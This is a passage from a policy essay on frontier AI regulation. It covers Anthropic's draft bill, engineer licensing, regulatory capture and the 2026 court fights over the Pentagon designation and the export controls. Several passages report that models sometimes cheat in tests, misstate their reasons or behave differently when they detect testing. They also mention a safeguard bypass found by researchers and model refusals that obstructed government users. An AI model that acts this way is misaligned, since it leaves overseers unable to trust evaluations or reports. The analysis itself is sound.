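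Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the threshold would prevent officials from blocking a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Anthropic correctly replied that the figures came from California law, but that law uses them only to help define which risks a developer must plan for and describe. Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when the government may step in, and officials would have to show in advance that harm on that scale was imminent. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the whole industry but would have fallen far short of the threshold.

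Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, said that the draft did too little for public safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that its definition of frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Both criticisms appear in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

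Charlie Bullock, who had called the June discussion draft the best federal framework yet, was more favourable and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when other developers had not. He found the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on officials' power to write detailed rules. He said someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those two powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks instead that Anthropic was protecting its business.

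Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics on 18 October. He said the draft was meant for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws, reconsider the threshold, and propose ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the role of the courts, because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses that power. He pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that this is a big improvement on earlier proposals.

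Anthropic's motives remain unclear, because a company that sincerely feared political abuse could have written the same clause as one that wanted to avoid being stopped. The conflict of interest would create this doubt even if everyone at Anthropic had acted in good faith. The promised changes came only after someone leaked the draft. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the draft departed from what Anthropic had advocated in public, so legislators who had relied on the company's reputation might have accepted weaker rules than it claimed to support.

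### Engineers as a licensed profession

If engineers know the dangers but employers can overrule them, the law could strengthen the engineers' position. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes this in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), blaming much of the harm from AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors need one to practise medicine. They would have to complete training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards written by the profession. Those who fell short could lose their licence and their livelihood.

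Sharma's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the virus. Some took only four weeks to build, test and put into use. Later reviews found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients. Sharma argues that engineers who risked a malpractice case would have hesitated.

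A licence could also make it easier for engineers to refuse an order. At present, a manager can replace an engineer who refuses to skip a test with someone more willing. If every qualified replacement had the same duty and could lose the same licence, the threat of dismissal would be weaker. A professional code could state what researchers may tell outside evaluators, as legal codes state when lawyers may break a client's confidence. An independent board could hear disputes like the one at OpenAI.

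One difficulty with malpractice law is that it usually judges professionals against what competent colleagues would have done. Structural engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand, but nobody can yet guarantee how a frontier model will behave, so an AI engineer might follow every accepted practice and still release something catastrophic. Standards would improve with time, but the profession might not have the decades that medicine had to learn from its accidents.

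Responsibility is also hard to assign. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. The law could require a licensed engineer to approve each release, as one must for the plans of many public structures. But the company would choose the engineer, and would presumably avoid those known for refusing approval.

American engineering licensing shows how easily employers can escape such a system. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so many of the people who design cars and aircraft need no licence. A duty to speak up may also achieve little unless engineers have the power to stop the work. In 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day.

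Sharma would let engineers regulate themselves, although she doesn't trust their employers to do the same. Other professions have used self-regulation to limit competition and shield incompetent members, and AI engineers would also have a financial reason to be lenient if they still owned shares in the companies whose models they approved. A licensing law could restrict those shareholdings and put members of the public on the disciplinary board. A legislature would still need to decide how much risk the engineers may accept.

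## Regulatory capture, over-caution and delay

Even if the law strengthened engineers' position, someone outside the companies would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A public agency could do this, but it might end up serving the industry it regulates, block products that would do more good than harm, or act too late.

Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. Officials who keep their distance from developers are harder to win over, but they hear about new dangers later. A deadline speeds up decisions but leaves less time to find hidden faults. Broad powers let officials act quickly but give companies more reason to influence them.

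### How an industry wins over its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation for themselves and governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit.

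Established companies would usually rather have the government keep rivals out than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and more than 5,000 applicants a year were asking for licences.

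Voters put up with this because each loses so little. The oil import quotas of the time cost Americans about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had enough at stake to hire lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) attributes this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

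Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the railways' average journey was short. He found this pattern across the 48 states, after allowing for the quality of the roads and the number of trucks on farms. The purpose was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

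### Capture through information and careers

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Officials who get their facts from a company may come to see problems as the company does. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody has offered her a job. Other groups can capture an agency too. Doctors or lawyers who feared losing work to AI might persuade a regulator to keep it out of their professions.

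For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influenced which issues policymakers discussed, and in ten they described influence over academics. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler's theory is mainly about rules that keep competitors out. Most also thought that the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

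Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on AI submitted to American agencies to see whether companies might also get their way by giving officials more technical evidence than anyone else can match. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

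Businesses therefore don't seem to be overwhelming officials with evidence in public comments. But companies can also make their case through lobbyists and in private meetings, and a count of citations doesn't show which comments persuaded anyone.

### What would prove capture

A company's gain from a rule is a good reason to investigate regulatory capture, but it doesn't prove it. People often treat it as proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this inference because almost any rule benefits somebody. They compare it to convicting a man of murdering his father because the neighbours heard the two arguing.

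Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required and to show that policy moved away from it, towards the industry's interests. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. Even the case against the Civil Aeronautics Board may not meet the last condition. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, since people rarely agree on what the public interest is. This standard is sensible for judging an agency's past, but legislators don't need proof of capture to bar a new agency's staff from owning shares in developers.

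Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that most capture is weak. A weakly captured AI agency could therefore still be better than none, because without an agency the developers make the decisions themselves. A strongly captured one could be worse than none, since it would also keep out competitors and give the public false reassurance.

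### Whether AI rules would protect the leading developers

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). He repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet.

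Safety rules can favour large companies. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that a company like his has the resources to comply with extra rules, while a new one might struggle, as Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* similarly argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily absorb compulsory safety audits, but a start-up of seven engineers could not. Suppose an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $20 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but twice the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

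In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that the California law Anthropic had supported spares small developers. This is a good answer for the seven engineers. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, where the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties start at $5 billion, where it would be 0.4%.

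The exemption also carries a risk, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. A threshold based only on revenue would exempt such a company, however capable its models became. A threshold based on AI spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, could cover it and would still exempt nearly all start-ups.

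Anthropic's defenders have a harder time answering concerns about open models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that these models could be the greatest long-term competition for closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could publish the weights of the most capable ones. An exemption for small companies would help only if it covered this duty. The rule might still be right, but legislators should weigh the lost competition against its benefits.

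In September 2026 Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down by themselves, because their two companies led the field. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). His test doesn't work, because a sincere company might also be afraid to slow down alone.

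Sacks has not met Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. Anthropic has lobbied hard, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so policy has not yet moved in the direction he fears. Developers have got more of what they wanted from the voluntary White House accord, an outcome closer to what the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. Legislators who receive a developer's draft bill should therefore check what it leaves out as well as whom it burdens. Mother Jones points out, for example, that Anthropic's draft would not let officials block a model on the grounds that criminals could use it for fraud.

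### When officials block too much

Tim Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, would rather leave the power that AI creates to people who want money than to officials who want control. He thinks the desire for power, unlike greed, is never satisfied. But even an official with no love of power can block too much because she expects more blame for harm than credit for benefits.

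Suppose a new model will bring society a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a harm of 100 if it doesn't. Call the chance of harm p. Releasing the model is worthwhile on average if 10 × (1 − p) is more than 100 × p. The two are equal when p is 10/110, so society should block the model if the chance of harm is above about 9.1%.

Now suppose the official who approves the model gets all the blame for any harm but credit for only a tenth of the benefit, because patients cured by AI will not thank her. She compares 1 × (1 − p) with 100 × p and blocks the model if p, the probability of harm, is above 1/101, or about 1%. A developer that receives the whole benefit and bears 5% of the harm compares 10 × (1 − p) with 5 × p and holds the model back only if p is above 10/15, or about 67%.

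| Who decides | Blocks above | If the chance of harm is 5% | If the chance of harm is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 9.1% | Releases, for an average gain of 4.5 | Blocks, because release would lose 12 on average |
| Official | 1% | Blocks | Blocks |
| Developer | 67% | Releases | Releases |

At a 5% risk, the official wrongly blocks the model and society misses an average gain of 4.5, while at 20% the developer wrongly releases it and society loses 12 on average. The developer's assumed share of the benefit is generous, since users get much of the value of a new product. But even with only a fifth of the benefit, the developer would release the model at any risk up to 29%.

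The gap between the developer's threshold and society's widens when the possible harm is catastrophic. If that harm is 10,000, society should block the model when the chance of harm is above 0.1%, and the official blocks it above 0.01%. A developer whose company is worth only 5 still can't lose more than that, so it releases the model at any risk up to 67%. Officials' over-caution is therefore a better argument against strict control of ordinary products than against strict control of models that might kill thousands of people.

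Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for damage their products cause, than on government approval. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would also block above 9.1%. The EU's strict new product liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability should work well for damage that a company can afford to pay for, but it can't make a bankrupt company compensate the victims of a disaster.

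Officials can also require testing before they decide whether to approve or block a model. Suppose society loses 0.2 in benefits during a month of testing, and the tests catch half of the harmful models. At a 5% chance of harm, releasing only models that pass brings an average gain of 6.8, compared with 4.5 for immediate release and zero for a ban.

### Evidence from drugs and nuclear power

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work as well as that they are safe. Kelsey was right, and President Kennedy gave her a medal that year, but officials rarely receive such recognition for approving a useful drug early.

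The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had more than halved after the 1962 law. He estimated that patients lost more by waiting for good drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and that many of the missing drugs might not have worked. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

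According to Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman also argues that drug approval costs small companies more than large ones, even where it protects patients. So over-caution can have the same effect on competition as capture, although nobody intends it.

In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA should be for different diseases. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. They thought the chance should be about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By their reckoning, the FDA was far too strict on drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient on those for prostate cancer. The result depends on how they weighed side effects against lives, but it suggests that officials aren't always too cautious.

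Blame can also push officials to approve things faster. AIDS patients surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster approval, and the agency soon sped up its reviews of drugs for deadly diseases. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards, though FDA staff disputed their data. AI developers are better organised than most patients and would complain loudly about delays, so an AI regulator might be less cautious than the official in the calculation.

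Nuclear power provides weaker evidence. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, while air pollution from coal plants killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power did. But power companies had cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. For much of the period nobody applied to build a reactor, so the lack of approvals can't show how cautious the regulators were. Stricter safety rules did raise building costs, but historians and economists disagree about how much.

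### Why rules arrive late

Technology tends to change faster than the law, which is known as the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models that were not in the proposal. The Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026.

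California took about 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. Federal agencies can be slower. The Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to develop the workplace safety standards it issued between 1981 and 2010.

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Mythos about every two and a half months. At that rate, a developer would release about 16 models in the time the EU took to pass its law. Delay doesn't always leave developers free of controls. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the White House improvised its own because legislators were slow.

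Acting earlier only partly solves the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choices that are easy to reverse. A developer could follow this advice by first offering a model only through its own servers, where it can correct mistakes, and publishing the weights later if no serious danger appears.

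### Setting goals instead of methods

Amodei worried that the precise tests in California's earlier bill would "quickly become out of date", according to KQED. A law could instead set a goal, such as preventing amateurs from getting working instructions for a biological weapon from a model, and let testers update their methods. The EU does something similar by putting broad duties in the AI Act and the details in a code of practice, which is easier to revise.

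A law's goal has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether a developer has missed it. If the law asks only for "reasonable" safeguards, developers and officials will have to settle what that means case by case. This gives developers more opportunities to influence the answer, so a law worded broadly to avoid delay can increase the risk of capture. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing its tests and reviewing them every six months, but it would need technical staff who could argue with the developers.

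### Regulators that use AI

Officials could also use AI to search thousands of test records or draft rules. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks which decisions officials could safely hand over to AI. He starts from American administrative law, which has long dealt with the similar problem of how Congress and the courts can control agencies that know more than they do.

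Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must speak clearly if it wants the agency to decide a major question. When an agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. It must also give its real reasons, not ones it invented later, and courts take a "hard look" at whether it considered the evidence. Judges can check all this even if they can't tell whether the agency's technical answer is right.

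Caputo would apply similar conditions to AI. A system could work out when a new model needs full safety tests, for example, if people had given it clear guidance and an accountable human made the final decision. People might keep more control over critical limits on risk and the military use of autonomous AI.

An AI system's real reasons may be hard to know. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually inspect them better than anyone can inspect an official's motives. For now, though, models that sometimes cheat in tests might also misstate their reasons. An agency that used Anthropic's model to judge Anthropic would depend on the company for judgement as well as information. It could reduce this dependence by comparing several developers' models or running an open one on its own computers.

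AI would speed up research and drafting more than the rest of the process. The public would still need time to read a proposal, and slow drafting is not why Congress has spent years on AI legislation.

### Lawyers in America and engineers in China

The analyst Dan Wang (2025), in *Empire of Engineers*, blames much of America's slowness on lawyers. He calls the United States a "lawyerly society" that is good at blocking things, both good and bad, and China an "engineering state" that builds at great speed. In 2002 all nine members of the Chinese Communist Party's top committee had trained as engineers. Since 1980 China has built highways totaling twice the length of the American system and 20 times as much high-speed railway as Japan has. California has no working high-speed track after almost two decades of trying, according to Noahpinion's *Book Review*.

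Wang lived in China for six years and thinks its engineers fail badly when they treat people as quantities to adjust. The one-child policy of 1980 owed much to Song Jian, a missile scientist who used the mathematics of control systems to project China's population. Officials carried out the policy with forced sterilisations and abortions. The Irish Times (2025) reports that China carried out almost as many abortions over three and a half decades as the United States now has people, though not all of them were forced. During the pandemic, officials confined millions of people to their homes for weeks, and Wang thinks they kept doing this long after it had stopped making sense.

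Engineers in government can also harm technology companies. Around 2021 Xi Jinping, who studied chemical engineering, imposed sudden restrictions that cut about $1 trillion from the value of Chinese tech firms within months. The companies had little legal protection. Wang concludes that China needs lawyers, or at least a way for people to refuse what the state has planned for them, and that America needs to recover its ability to build.

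His evidence shows that the two countries behave differently, but not that their leaders' professions are the reason. Made in China Journal's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’* cites a count in which engineers' share of the Politburo, the party's wider leadership, fell from 70% in 2002 to 20% in 2017, then rose to 33% in 2022. China kept building while the share fell. To explain the building, the article gives more weight to local governments' ability to take land, borrow from state-backed lenders and limit lawsuits.

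The American half of the contrast has a similar problem. Only three of the eight most recent presidents went to law school, according to the Revolving Door Project. Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, who oversaw some of the country's greatest building projects, were both lawyers. Wang himself argues, according to OSV's *China, US and our Collective Future*, that American lawyers changed from deal-makers into obstructionists after the 1960s. If so, the number of lawyers in power matters less than the rules they work under and who can use those rules to stop a project. An AI agency run entirely by engineers would still have to publish its proposals, respond to public comments and defend its decisions in court unless Congress changed the law.

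## Arbitrary government power and the role of courts

In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic without first following most of the public procedures that normally bind American agencies. It barred Anthropic from military work in March and forced two of the company's models offline in June.

The officials who did this answered to an elected president, so elected leaders were in control, but that is different from control by law. Voters choose who makes decisions, and the law sets how those people must decide and where their power ends. A president who closed a company because he disliked its owner would have the voters' authority but would still be using arbitrary power, which means power without a legal basis, stated reasons or the possibility of review. A court that faithfully applied a dictator's decrees would be following the law but enforcing decisions that lacked the voters'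 authority.

### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself.

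In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei defended these by arguing that Claude could not yet be trusted to kill without human supervision, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

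Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

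Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, both have military contracts, so Anthropic might not have survived if the Pentagon had enforced the ban literally.

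The formal decision followed on 3 March. It rested mainly on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

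### Two courts and two statutes

Lawfare reported that no American company was known to have received such a designation before and that no court had interpreted either of the laws involved. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a 2010 law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
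| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, 25 September |

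Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The evidence undermined Michael's memo. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see how it is used, change it or shut it down. To alter its behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government stopped relying on its claim of a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Its only remaining justification was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism.

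In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority worried about what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. Judge Gregory Katsas notes that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that these refusals had already obstructed some government users. He also mentions a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as saying that a defence system running on Claude might therefore "fail to engage".

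Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals happened at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another contractor a question. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought they were irrelevant because the 2018 law applies to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading any of them could meet the law's definition if its refusals worried the Pentagon.

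The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, since the company had won military work despite campaigning for AI safety for years. His argument appears at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had also been in place for years without trouble, and that nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The ultimatum supports Katsas, since it was about the contract. But a buyer who can't agree on terms normally buys elsewhere, so a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors are easier to explain as punishment.

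Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

After these rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026),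 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a vendor may set terms

The Pentagon's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the armed forces use force.
2. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. An AI vendor can build its objections into the product, so soldiers might discover them in combat.
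4. The Pentagon may therefore insist on all lawful uses and exclude any vendor that refuses.

Thayer (2026) gives a moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

The first step is right in a democracy, but "lawful" gives the executive more room than it seems to. Officials often decide for themselves what the law allows, and nobody can challenge them when a programme is secret. The National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans for years under a law that its lawyers thought allowed it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not, but it could rule only because Edward Snowden had leaked the programme. Limits on autonomous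 weapons have a similar weakness, because the main American one is a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

Anthropic argues that a supplier is free to choose what it sells. It says it knows where its models fail, and that the government can find another vendor but can't punish it for refusing or for explaining why. Its technical knowledge supports one of its two restrictions more than the other. Engineers can measure how often a model mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but they have no special insight into whether the government should be able to combine every American's movements, purchases and messages into one file. Anthropic may refuse on moral grounds to help build such a file, but its view deserves no more weight than anyone else's when the country decides what to permit.

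The second step of the Pentagon's argument fails when a vendor simply declines to sell, unless no other vendor can do the work. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon kept full control of its operations and used other companies, so Google's refusal wasn't a veto.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest against a vendor that can switch off its system while it is in use. Excluding a vendor that can do this from combat systems would be reasonable even if its owner meant well. In 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to turn on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. A private citizen therefore helped decide a military operation in a war between two states.

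Anthropic doesn't have a switch, but it does control training, so the difficult cases are restrictions that it adds to a model before delivery. If the company discloses them, the military can test the model, plan around its refusals or reject it. Hidden restrictions would be sabotage, and testing might miss them because models sometimes detect a test and behave differently. The Pentagon could have built a serious case on that weakness in testing. But it never discussed in its record why its own tests would fail, or which milder measures it had considered, such as requiring Anthropic to disclose every restriction.

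Finally, suppose the government is the only lawful buyer. Congress might decide, for example, that a model able to design cyberweapons is too dangerous for anyone else to own. A company that lost its only customer would have to close, so exclusion would be far harsher for it than for an ordinary contractor. But if no other company could build the model, its refusal to sell would leave the country without one. Neither side could do without the other, so a law would have to fix the terms in advance. Hegseth's boycott would have pushed Anthropic some way towards this position by driving off its private customers.

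### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company had to cut off every customer. The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

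The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually, while the government cleared Mythos 5 for release to American organisations.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from other countries, and American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. They fit this danger badly because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users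 by nationality, an order aimed only at foreigners would have left the American criminal's access in place. Officials seem to have used export controls because that power was available to them.

Anthropic could have done little in court within 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a company is left mainly with constitutional claims. Anthropic still said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process" that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

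In the same month, the White House reportedly pressured OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. That pressure also ended within weeks, and it left even less for a judge to examine. Officials can apply this kind of pressure without a statute or written reasons. A company that gives in has no order to appeal, and outsiders can't tell whether it gave in because of the evidence or because it feared what officials might do next.

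### Government by presidential request

The American law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman criticise presidential regulation, in which a president steers private business directly, often with powers that Congress granted for national security or foreign affairs. In *Trade and the Separation of Powers* (2019), they examined an older version of the problem. Congress had given presidents wide powers over trade because trade affects foreign relations, and presidents could use those powers to shape the domestic economy with few checks.

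The same objection applies to AI. When an agency makes a general rule, every developer can read it, and a court can ask whether the agency treated similar companies alike. When a president deals with one company at a time, nobody knows what the next one must do. Anthropic's case shows how confusing this can be. In one year, the administration called the company a threat to national security in February, discussed working together on Mythos in April, shut down two of its models in June, and invited Amodei to sign the White House accord in September. A company treated this way has good reason to agree to requests that have no legal basis.

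Presidents are also exempt from some of the law that binds agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by acting without authority from Congress (National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026)). She could still hold that his order violated the company's constitutional rights to free speech and fair process.

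Defenders of presidential action answer that only the executive could have acted in time. If a widely available model can break into computer systems and someone finds a way round its safeguards, criminals may need only days to exploit it, while Congress and the agencies take far longer to act. These defenders therefore think an imperfect power was better than none on 12 June.

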